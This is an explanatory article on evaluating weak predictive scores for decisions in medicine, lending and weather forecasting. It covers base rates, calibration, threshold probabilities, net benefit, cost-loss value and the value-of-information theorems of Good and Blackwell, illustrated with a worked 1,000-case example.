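# When weak predictors should and should not guide automated decisions

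## What a weak predictor is and how a prediction becomes a decision

Hospitals, courts, schools and lenders use predictors to help decide whom to treat, detain, tutor or turn down. A predictor is a rule, score or statistical model that estimates the likelihood of an outcome, such as a patient developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a released defendant being arrested again, or a pupil leaving school early. Many of these predictors are weak. They rank cases only somewhat better than chance, and many of the people they flag never have the outcome.

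A weak predictor should be compared with the realistic alternatives, which are treating every case the same way or using a rule simple enough to remember. Beating chance is a low bar, because nobody would otherwise decide about sepsis or bail at random. Whether the predictor should guide a decision depends on what it would replace, what action follows from it, and how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. The same score may be useful for deciding who gets a text-message reminder and useless for deciding who gets surgery.

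### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 will have the outcome. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome, is therefore 10%. A predictor flags 60 of the 100 cases that will have the outcome, so its sensitivity is 60%. It also flags 270 of the 900 that will not, so its false-positive rate is 30%.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | All |
|---|---|---|---|
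| Flagged | 60 | 270 | 330 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 630 | 670 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 flagged cases, 60 (18.2%) have the outcome. This share is called the positive predictive value. Of the 670 unflagged cases, 40 (6.0%) have the outcome. A vendor could truthfully advertise that flagged cases have three times the risk of the rest, even though more than four in five flags are false alarms and the flag misses 40% of the cases with the outcome.

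Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that were flagged. But nobody knows the outcome at the moment of prediction, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a guide to the measures that medical researchers use. A nurse looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. That share depends on the base rate. If the same flag is used in a setting where only 10 of 1,000 cases have the outcome, it picks out 6 of them along with 297 others. Its positive predictive value falls to 2%, although its sensitivity and false-positive rate have not changed.

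Accuracy, the share of cases that a predictor classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The flag classifies 690 of the 1,000 cases correctly, while a rule that flags nobody gets 900 right. Accuracy gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms, so when the outcome is rare, it is very hard for a predictor to be more accurate than a rule that flags nobody.

### Ranking cases and getting the probabilities right

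Discrimination is how well a predictor ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. Its usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

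With the flag in the example, only the case with the outcome is flagged in 42% of such draws (0.6 × 0.7), and only the other case is flagged in 12% (0.4 × 0.3). In the remaining 46%, both cases or neither are flagged, which counts as a tie. Adding half the ties to the 42% gives an AUC of 0.65.

A weak predictor, for practical purposes, is one with an AUC between roughly 0.55 and 0.75. When the outcome is a quantity, such as a school grade, a weak predictor is one that explains little of the variance, or spread, in the results. The flag is also weak by this measure, since predicting 18.2% for some people and 6.0% for the rest, instead of 10% for everyone, explains just under 4% of the variance.

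The borders of that range are a convention, and published conventions for grading the AUC are unreliable. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected these grading scales and found that they contradict each other. An AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 is "poor" on one scale and "acceptable" on another, and none of the scales has a scientific basis. The researchers also extracted 306,888 AUC values from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical literature. Compared with the smooth distribution that would be expected, there were too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. They interpret this as a sign that some research teams rework their analyses until the AUC passes a threshold, which is a reason to be slightly more suspicious of a published AUC of 0.71 than of one of 0.68.

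Even an accurately estimated AUC is not enough to decide whether to use a predictor. Van Calster and colleagues state that no AUC value makes a model useful, because the measure ignores the consequences of mistakes.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 20% of cases with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg illustrate the problem by dividing every predicted risk by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer is now told that his risk is 4%, so he declines the biopsy that might have found it. Similarly, if the predictor in the running example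 reported 1.8% and 0.6% instead of 18.2% and 6.0%, its AUC would still be 0.65, but anyone who acts only on risks above 10% would never act.

Milder miscalibration also occurs in strong models. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, reached an AUC of 0.91 in Van Calster and colleagues' case study of 894 women, but 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it had predicted. A weak predictor can also be well calibrated, but its probabilities then stay close to the base rate. At the extreme, a predictor that assigns the base rate to every case is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.5.

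### Where to draw the line

A probability is not yet a decision. Somebody has to fix the threshold probability, the probability of the outcome above which acting is better than not acting, and the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. One error is to act on a case that does not have the outcome. The other is to leave alone a case that does. Suppose that leaving a true case alone is *r* times as costly as acting needlessly. For a case with probability *p*, holding back then costs *p* × *r* on average, and acting costs 1 − *p*. The two are equal when

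*p* = 1 / (1 + *r*).

Pauker and Kassirer brought this threshold into medicine almost half a century ago (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024, *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*). "Cost" means how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one, counting pain, money, lost time and anything else that matters.

Suppose, for example, that a traveller is deciding whether to leave for the airport half an hour early in case of a traffic jam. The half hour is worth £10 to her, and she loses it whether or not there is a jam. Missing the flight would cost her £200. If there is a jam, leaving at the normal time costs her £190 more than leaving early. If there is none, leaving early costs her £10 more. So *r* is 190/10 = 19, and the threshold is 1 in 20, or 5%. She should leave early even if jam warnings are wrong nine times out of ten, because a 10% chance of a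 jam is still above the threshold.

Few doctors could put a figure on the harm of treating a patient needlessly or of failing to treat one. Nixon and colleagues get round this by calculating how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify treatment. They describe a healthy 40-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A routine urine test finds bacteria, though she has no symptoms of infection, and her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is about 6%. Giving her antibiotics now is worthwhile only if failing to treat a coming infection is at least about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly (0.94 divided by 0.06). Many doctors could judge whether that ratio is too high, even if they couldn't put a figure on either error. Nixon and colleagues doubt that the true ratio is anywhere near 16, because antibiotics have side effects and promote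 resistance. They recommend watching and waiting, as treatment guidelines do.

Thresholds vary widely with the action. Clinicians may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before they start toxic chemotherapy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these two cases as opposite extremes. Thresholds also vary between people facing the same choice. Van Calster and colleagues report that when clinicians from several countries discussed how likely cancer must be to justify extensive rather than conservative ovarian surgery, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

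The threshold also depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug breaks even for patients whose risk is 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, it would break even at 5%, and the same predictor should then be used to treat patients whose risk is between 5% and 10% as well.

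For this reason, the predictor's statistics cannot determine the threshold. Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two measures as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold equal to the base rate, regardless of the action.

### Net benefit

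Once there is a threshold, there is also an exchange rate between the two errors. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9: whoever adopts it accepts up to nine needless actions for each true case found. Net benefit uses that rate to put gains and losses on one scale. With *n* cases, *TP* true positives (flagged cases that have the outcome), *FP* false positives (flagged cases that do not) and a threshold *t*, it is

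NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert the expenses to dollars before subtracting them from the income. In net benefit, the income is true cases found, the expenses are false alarms, and the exchange rate is *t*/(1 − *t*).

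At a threshold of 10%, the flag in the example has a net benefit of 60/1,000 − (270/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.03. This figure is meaningful only in comparison with the two default strategies, acting on every case and acting on none, which need no predictor. Acting on every case finds all 100 true cases but takes 900 needless actions, so its net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0. Acting on none also has a net benefit of 0, so the flag is better than either default at this threshold.

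Net benefit is measured in true positives per person, so a net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding 3 true cases in every 100 people with no false alarms. The flag actually finds 6 in every 100, but its false alarms cancel half of that benefit. Adding up the harm directly gives the same answer. If each needless action counts as 1 and each missed case as 9, acting on all 1,000 people causes a total harm of 900, and so does acting on no one (100 missed cases × 9). Following the flag causes a total harm of 630, with 270 from false alarms and 360 from the 40 missed cases. That is 270 less than acting on everyone, which is equivalent to sparing 27 people in every 100 a needless action without missing any cases.

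This example favors the flag. The two defaults tie because the threshold happens to equal the base rate, which is where the flag's advantage over the better default is largest. At other thresholds the advantage is smaller, and the flag can do worse than the better default.

Vickers and colleagues work through a hypothetical case of that sort. One hundred men have raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, and 25 of them have high-grade cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. At a threshold of 10%, doing a biopsy only on men with a positive result has a net benefit of 16.4%, and doing one on everybody has a net benefit of 16.7%. The marker is informative (its AUC works out at about 0.61), but using it would make care slightly worse. Of the 28 men with a negative result, 3 have high-grade cancer. That is 10.7%, still above the threshold, so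 a doctor who accepts the threshold should offer those men a biopsy too. The marker doesn't help a doctor willing to do 20 biopsies to find one such cancer either, since the net benefit is then 19.4% with it and 21.1% without.

The exchange rate is subjective because the decision is, and refusing to name a threshold only hides that. Vickers and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation over a range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold; a plot of the results is called a decision curve. For weak predictors, it can matter more that the basic formula leaves out the burden of obtaining the prediction. If the prediction required a magnetic resonance scan, and doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer even if the scan were perfect, we would subtract 1/30, or about 0.033, from the net benefit. That would eliminate the flag's entire benefit in the running example. A prediction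 drawn from data already on file needs little or no such deduction.

The older measures are still useful because a poor net benefit may come from bad ranking or from bad probabilities, and these have different remedies. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guide by Van Calster and colleagues, lists four essentials to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the outcome.

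### Triggering, recommending, informing

The formula for net benefit assumes that every flagged case, and no other, gets the action. Practice comes closer to this when people base more of the decision on the score.

A score can trigger an action by itself, as when a lender's website refuses a loan application without an employee seeing it. It can recommend an action that a person may decline. Or it can only show a probability and leave the decision to the reader. Writers on clinical prediction call tools that recommend an action "directive" and tools that only show a probability "assistive", a distinction that *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* attributes to Reilly and Evans.

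Medical regulators draw a similar line. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* includes a grid that sorts software by whether its output is used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or only to inform it. For patients in a critical condition, these uses fall into risk categories IV, III and II, with IV the highest. The grid does not exactly match the other division because it sorts software by how much weight its information carries, not by whether a human is involved. The IMDRF, the international forum behind the grid, has since added in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) that software's "capacity for varied degrees of autonomy" is itself a source of risk.

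A score meant only to inform a decision may in practice determine it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends banks a score for a person's ability to repay, and it argued that the banks make the decisions. A German court found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

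A score can also inform people without improving outcomes. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies in one Dutch hospital of a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The model was a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.68. The first study was a randomised trial with 79 physicians and over 12,000 patients, in which half of the physicians saw only their patients' predicted risk on screen. They gave more preventive drugs than the other physicians, but their patients were no less likely to have nausea or vomiting. In the second study, the researchers added a recommendation to each predicted risk. Prescribing then changed substantially, and fewer patients had nausea and vomiting.

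The second study compared periods before and after the change, without randomisation, and 34 of its 42 attending physicians had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results. So some of the improvement may have had other causes. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation is the most likely explanation, because the changes in prescribing and outcomes both varied with the predicted risk.

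## When a prediction can change the right decision

A flag splits cases into two groups with different risks. Following it makes sense only if the right action differs between the groups, so the threshold probability must be above the risk of the unflagged cases and below the risk of the flagged ones. In the running example these risks are 6.0% and 18.2%, so the flag can help someone whose threshold is 10% or 15%, but not someone whose threshold is 5% or 20%.

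Both limits come from comparing the flag with a default strategy. If the default is to act on nobody, using the flag finds 60 true cases but causes 270 needless actions. The flag is better than this default if missing a case is more than 4.5 times as bad as acting needlessly (270/60), which corresponds to a threshold below 1/(1 + 4.5), or 18.2%. If the default is to act on everybody, using the flag spares 630 people a needless action but misses 40 cases. The flag is better than this default if missing a case is less than 15.75 times as bad as acting needlessly (630/40), which corresponds to a threshold above 1/(1 + 15.75), or 6.0%.

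Net benefit gives the same answer. At a threshold of 5%, acting on everyone has a net benefit of 0.053, compared with 0.046 for following the flag, because following the flag means not acting on 670 people whose 6% risk is high enough to justify action. At a threshold of 20%, acting on nobody has a net benefit of 0, compared with −0.0075 for following the flag, because even the flagged people's risk is too low to justify action. The flag is as informative at these thresholds as at 10%, but following it at either one produces a worse result than ignoring it.

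The prostate marker in Vickers and colleagues' example divides patients into two groups, with risks of 10.7% and 30.6%. Both risks are above 10%, so the marker would not change the decision of a doctor who uses a 10% threshold. It would help a doctor who uses a 20% threshold, because only one group is above it.

### The condition in likelihood ratios

The condition is easier to carry from one setting to another when it is written in odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, so a base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies those odds. For a flagged case it is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.6/0.3 = 2. For an unflagged case it is (1 − sensitivity) divided by (1 − false-positive rate), here 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. With *t* for the threshold and *p* for the probability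 before the prediction, the flag is worth following when

(1 − sensitivity)/(1 − false-positive rate) < [*t*/(1 − *t*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)] < sensitivity/false-positive rate.

The middle term is the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. In the example it has to lie between 0.57 and 2. At a threshold of 10% it is 1. At 5% it is 0.47, which is too low, and at 20% it is 2.25, which is too high.

The highest threshold odds at which the flag helps are only 3.5 times the lowest, whatever the base rate. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter on diagnosis, uses a bedside flu test with a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%, for which the same ratio is 57. A weak predictor can still change decisions, but only for people whose threshold is close to the base rate.

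Whether a test can change the right decision therefore depends partly on the patient's chance of disease beforehand. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of the exercise electrocardiogram, which detects about 70% of patients with coronary artery disease and gives a false alarm in about 15% of those without it. A man with typical angina (chest pain closely linked to exertion) has a 90% chance of disease before the test. An abnormal result raises this to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment well below 76%, so neither result affects what they do. When the pain is less typical, the chance beforehand is about two in three. An abnormal result raises it to about 90% and a normal one lowers it to about 41%. A treatment threshold could easily fall between those figures, in which case the result would determine whether to treat.

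The likelihood ratios are estimates, and sometimes poor ones. The same chapter lists 13 studies of CT scans used to detect whether lung cancer has spread to the middle of the chest. Across those studies, the likelihood ratio of an abnormal scan ranged from 0.5, which would make spread less likely, to 37. Such errors matter more for a weak predictor because its useful range is already narrow.

### When the prediction itself has a cost

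Pauker and Kassirer had already introduced the treatment threshold to medicine when they extended it to testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They held the treatment threshold fixed and asked which patients a doctor should test. If a patient's risk is so low that even a positive result would not justify treatment, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If the risk is so high that treatment would be justified even after a negative result, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should test only patients whose risk falls between these two levels.

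The UCSF chapter gives the example of a flu drug that costs $60 and shortens the illness by about a day, which the chapter values at $160. Treating a patient who has flu therefore gains $100, and treating one who doesn't wastes $60. The treatment threshold is 60/(60 + 100), or 37.5%. If the bedside test is free, it is worth using on patients whose chance of flu is between about 4% and 70%. If the test were only as good as the flag in the running example, that range would shrink to 23% to 51%.

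A cost narrows the range from both ends. Let *C* be the cost of treating someone needlessly, *B* the benefit lost by not treating someone who has the disease, and *T* the cost of the test, including any pain, risk or delay. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds the lower limit by setting the expected cost of testing equal to that of treating nobody. The upper limit comes from setting it equal to the expected cost of treating everybody:

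lower limit = (false-positive rate × *C* + *T*) / (sensitivity × *B* + false-positive rate × *C*)

upper limit = ((1 − false-positive rate) × *C* − *T*) / ((1 − sensitivity) × *B* + (1 − false-positive rate) × *C*)

In the flu example, a charge of $10 per patient changes the useful range as follows.

| Chance of flu at which testing is worthwhile | Test is free | Test costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside flu test | 4% to 70% | 17% to 57% |
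| Weak flag | 23% to 51% | 36% to 39% |

With the $10 charge, the bedside test is still useful for many patients, but the weak flag is useful for almost none. The flag is not worth buying for any patient if it costs more than $11.25, and the limit for the bedside test is $26.25. *T* includes the cost of the time staff spend reading and answering a score's alerts, even when software calculates the score from existing records.

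This assumes that somebody knows the treatment threshold, but experts can disagree about it by a factor of ten. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of how probable tuberculosis should be before a doctor treats it. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at around 2–3%. When asked directly, most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%.

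A predictor that sorted patients into groups with risks of 6.0% and 18.2% would be useless to a doctor with a threshold of 3%, who should treat both groups, or to one with a threshold of 20%, who should treat neither. Part of the gap between these thresholds may come from regret, since clinicians seem to mind a death caused by needless treatment more than one caused by the untreated disease. In a Rwandan study in the review, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% when the researchers included cost and regret. At 11.9%, the predictor would be useful because doctors should treat only the higher-risk group. Settling the threshold would help these doctors more than slightly improving the predictor's AUC.

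### Beating the base rate

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that psychologists who classify patients with test scores or lists of signs should make more correct decisions than they would by using the base rate alone. They complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", so readers could not make this comparison. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its positive predictive value.

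The flag in the running example fails the accuracy test because it gets 69% of cases right, while a rule that flags nobody gets 90% right. To beat that rule on accuracy, a flag must produce more true positives than false positives, so its positive predictive value must exceed 50%. The accuracy test is therefore the threshold condition with the threshold fixed at 50%. A flag with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30% would be more accurate than both flagging nobody and flagging everybody only if the base rate were between 33% and 64%.

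A threshold of 50% is correct when the two errors are equally bad, but in medicine they often are not. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* suggests that the threshold for giving antibiotics for pneumonia may be below 10%, because the treatment is safe and works well. At a threshold of 10%, the flag in the running example is worth following even though it makes 310 errors and flagging nobody makes only 100, because most of the 310 are false alarms, which are less harmful than missed cases.

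Accuracy can be misleading even for a much stronger test, such as screening mammography. The UCSF chapter considers women in their forties, of whom 28 in 10,000 have invasive breast cancer. Mammography finds 21 of the 28 and gives 698 false alarms. It is right about 93% of the time, while predicting that every woman is healthy would be right 99.7% of the time. A woman's risk is 2.9% after a positive mammogram and 0.075% after a negative one. The higher risk is still far too low to justify major surgery, but it may well justify another scan. Whether mammography beats doing nothing therefore depends on what follows a positive result. *Assessing the skill of yes/no predictions* notes that screening women without symptoms can be worth less than always predicting no disease if false alarms do enough harm.

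A prediction can also be almost perfectly accurate without changing anyone's plans. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Meehl and Rosen were right to insist on a comparison with the base rate, and many published predictors still need one. But their way of scoring the comparison is weak because it counts every error the same.

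### What a weather forecast is worth

Meteorologists have a model for scoring forecasts when one kind of error is worse than the other. A user can pay a cost *C* to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if it comes. A council, for instance, can grit its roads or risk accidents on ice. Gritting is worth paying for when the probability of ice is greater than the cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, which is therefore the council's threshold probability. The traveller who considered leaving early for the airport had a cost-loss ratio of £10/£200, or 5%.

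Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, defines the relative value of a forecast as the share of the possible saving that it delivers:

*V* = (*E*(default) − *E*(forecast)) / (*E*(default) − *E*(perfect)).

Here *E* is the user's average expense. Always protecting costs *C* each time, and never protecting costs *pL* on average, where *p* is the base rate; the default is whichever is cheaper. With a perfect forecast the user would pay only before bad weather, at an average expense of *pC*. If *H* is the sensitivity, *F* the false-positive rate and *α* the cost-loss ratio, the formula becomes

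*V* = [min(*α*, *p*) − *Fα*(1 − *p*) + *Hp*(1 − *α*) − *p*] / [min(*α*, *p*) − *pα*].

The value is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is only as good as the default. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) advises users to go back to the default if the value is negative. For the flag in the running example, the value is 0.19 at a threshold of 8%, 0.30 at 10% and 0.12 at 15%. It is negative at 5% and 20%.

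A forecast's value always peaks where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* explains that always protecting and never protecting cost the same at that point, so knowing the base rate does not help the user choose between them, and a forecast has the most to add. When protection is very cheap or very expensive, one of these two defaults is hard to beat, because even occasional forecasting errors cost more than the default does.

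When *α* equals *p*, the formula reduces to *H* − *F*, which is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 for the flag. In the example, a threshold of 10% makes each of the 100 true cases count nine times as much as each of the 900 others, so the two groups carry equal weight. Finding 60% of the true cases achieves 60% of a perfect predictor's gain, and acting needlessly on 30% of the others loses 30% of that gain. This peak value doesn't depend on the base rate, so forecasts of two very different events have the same peak value if they have the same *H* − *F*.

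Meteorologists call this difference the Peirce skill score, after Charles Sanders Peirce. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* also traces net benefit to Peirce, whose formula added a profit for each true alarm and subtracted a loss for each false one. The length of the useful range is called the Clayton skill score, and a forecast can do well on one of these skill scores and badly on the other. For the flag, the Clayton score is 18.2% − 6.0%, or 12.2 percentage points.

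Real forecasts show the same pattern. In the winter of 2001–02, ECMWF's single yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead was worth up to 40% as much as a perfect forecast to users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3, but nothing to users whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. The few real cost-loss ratios that Richardson could collect were all below 0.2: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Users with ratios like these would have got nothing from that rain forecast, although it was clearly better than chance.

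### Scores with more than one cut-off

A score that gives probabilities lets each user act at their own threshold, while a yes-or-no flag imposes the same cut-off on everyone. In one set of ECMWF temperature forecasts, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting whenever the probability reached 10%. The same user would have got none of that value by waiting until the probability passed 50%.

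The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that perfectly calibrated probabilities are worth more than either the base rate or a yes-or-no forecast at every cost-loss ratio. The advantage can be tiny, though, and a signal too weak to move any case across the decision threshold is worth nothing. Murphy also found that badly calibrated probabilities can be worth less than the base rate to some users, although moderate miscalibration seldom had this effect in the examples he examined.

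A standard textbook example shows how small the advantage can get. Suppose a score follows a bell curve among people who will not have the outcome, and the same curve shifted up by 0.545 standard deviations among people who will. This shift gives an AUC of 0.65, the same as the flag's. The base rate is still 10%, and the score is perfectly calibrated.

The best cut-off is the score at which the slope of the receiver operating characteristic curve equals the threshold odds divided by the prior odds, a rule that *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* takes from Metz. The slope at any score is that score's likelihood ratio, so the rule means acting on everyone whose risk is above the threshold.

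At a threshold of 10%, the required slope is 1 and the cut-off falls halfway between the averages of the two groups. It flags 60.7% of the true cases and 39.3% of the others. In 1,000 people, that is about 61 true positives and 353 false positives, for a net benefit of about 21 per 1,000. At a threshold of 30%, the required slope is 3.86. The cut-off rises to 2.75 standard deviations above the average of the people without the outcome, which hardly anyone reaches. In 10,000 people, the score flags about 14 true cases and 27 others, for a net benefit of about 0.2 per 1,000.

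The table compares this score with the original flag. It gives the gain in net benefit over the better default strategy, in true positives per 1,000 people.

| Threshold probability | Flag (AUC 0.65) | Continuous score (AUC 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −6.8 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| 20% | −7.5 | 2.4 |
| 30% | −55.7 | 0.2 |

The AUC does not distinguish these two predictors, but a user with a threshold of 10% should prefer the flag and a user with any of the other three thresholds should prefer the score. The score never does harm here because its user adjusts the cut-off to the threshold and the probabilities are exactly right. In practice, either condition may fail. CAWCR warns that a forecast can deliver less than its potential value if conditions change or if users chose their cut-off from too small a sample. Even a modest amount of either problem would erase a gain of 0.2 per 1,000,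 and a gain that small would not justify the time someone spends reading the score.

Net benefit depends on the base rate as well as the threshold. If the same score were recalibrated and used in a population where 30% of people have the outcome, its net benefit at a threshold of 30% would be about 64 per 1,000 instead of 0.2, even though its AUC would still be 0.65.

Stronger predictors raise the same difficulty. Richardson describes ECMWF forecasts of heavy rain, an event with a base rate of 2%, that scored 0.65 on one common measure (twice the AUC, minus 1) and only 0.06 on another, the Brier skill score. Both scores are correct, but they reflect the forecasts' value to different groups of users. The first is close to the value for the users who benefit most, whose cost-loss ratio is near 2%. The second is the overall value for users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1,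 most of whom have little use for a forecast of such a rare event.

No single AUC is high enough for every decision. Whether a predictor is good enough depends on the action, the threshold, the base rate and the cost of obtaining the prediction. Decision curves drawn from past cases show how useful a predictor is across a range of thresholds. When the number of places is fixed, as in a tutoring scheme with room for 50 pupils, capacity sets the cut-off instead.

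## How much a little information is worth

Following the flag at a threshold of 20% is worse than treating nobody. But a doctor who sees the flag can ignore it and continue to treat nobody, which leaves her as well off as she was without it.

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a signal instead of before. It differs from the net benefit of following the signal, because someone who sees the signal can still ignore it. At a threshold of 20%, following the flag has a net benefit of −0.0075, but the flag's value of information is zero.

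### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative value for someone who uses it perfectly. The short version of the proof here follows Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Let *P*(*k*) be the probability that the signal gives the result *k*, and let *EU*(*a* | *k*) be the expected utility of action *a* given that result. Then

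*EU*(choose now) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*k*) × *EU*(*a* | *k*)

*EU*(look first) = Σ *P*(*k*) × [max over *a* of *EU*(*a* | *k*)].

The first line uses the same action for every result, while the second uses the best action for each result. For any given result, the best action is at least as good as the single action, so the second sum can never be smaller. The difference between the two lines is the value of information. It is zero when the same action is best whatever the signal shows, which for a flag means that the threshold is not between the two groups' risks.

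In the running example, at a threshold of 10%, acting on the flagged group has a net benefit of 30 true positives per 1,000 people, and acting on the unflagged group has a net benefit of −30. Someone who uses the flag can act only on the flagged group and get 30, but without it they get 0 whether they act on everyone or no one. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefits are −7.5 for the flagged group and −117.5 for the unflagged group, so the best choice is to act on no one, and the flag adds nothing.

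Good was not the first to reach this result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes a closely related argument about repeated bets that Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note he never published. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), later extended the theorem to people who are unsure what they have observed, provided they revise their probabilities by a suitable rule.

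### Where real systems break the conditions

The theorem applies only when predictions require no money or staff time and the user can decline to act on them. It therefore does not apply to software that acts on every flag. If a hospital automatically gives every flagged patient a treatment with a 20% threshold, it will lose the equivalent of 7.5 true positives per 1,000 patients. The same flag would do no harm if it were shown to an ideal doctor, who could ignore it.

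Miscalibration can cause the same loss even when the doctor makes the decision. Suppose the screen reports the flagged patients' risk as 25% when it is actually 18.2%. A doctor who believes this figure and treats patients whose risk is above 20% will treat all 330 of them. Her reasoning is correct given that figure, but she would have done better without the screen.

The last assumption is that getting the information does not change what the actions are worth. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, reading a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography spoils the novel. In another, a psychologist puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she expects you to choose, and she knows you well enough to be right. A bystander who saw where the dollar went offers you a note naming the box, which you think is 90% likely to be correct. You can expect to get the dollar if you don't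 read the note, but if you read it you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. The note is informative, but it replaces the habit that the psychologist relied on when she placed the dollar. A lender faces a more ordinary version of the problem if applicants learn what raises their credit scores and change that instead of their ability to repay.

### When one predictor is better for everybody

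Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. An organisation choosing between two predictors needs to compare one signal with another, and the statistician David Blackwell provided a way to do this in the early 1950s.

Suppose a faulty alert system loses a third of the flags at random. Sensitivity falls from 60% to 40% and the false-positive rate from 30% to 20%. People who are still flagged have the same 18.2% risk as before, but the risk among unflagged people rises from 6.0% to 7.7%. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit falls from 0.03 to 0.02. An ideal user would not prefer the faulty version at any threshold, because they could reproduce it from the original by discarding a third of the flags at random.

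Adding random noise to a signal produces a garbling of it, and every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original as with the garbling. Blackwell's theorem adds the less obvious converse. If every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with signal A as with signal B, then B must be a garbling of A, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. There are few pairs of real predictors in which one is a garbling of the other.

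The table compares the original flag with a more cautious one that has a sensitivity of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It gives each flag's value of information in true positives per 1,000 people.

| | Original flag | Cautious flag |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Risk of flagged cases | 18.2% | 40.0% |
| Value at a 10% threshold | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Value at a 20% threshold | 0 | 18.8 |

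A doctor with a 10% threshold should choose the original flag, and a doctor with a 20% threshold should choose the cautious one, despite its lower AUC. Neither flag is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the threshold.

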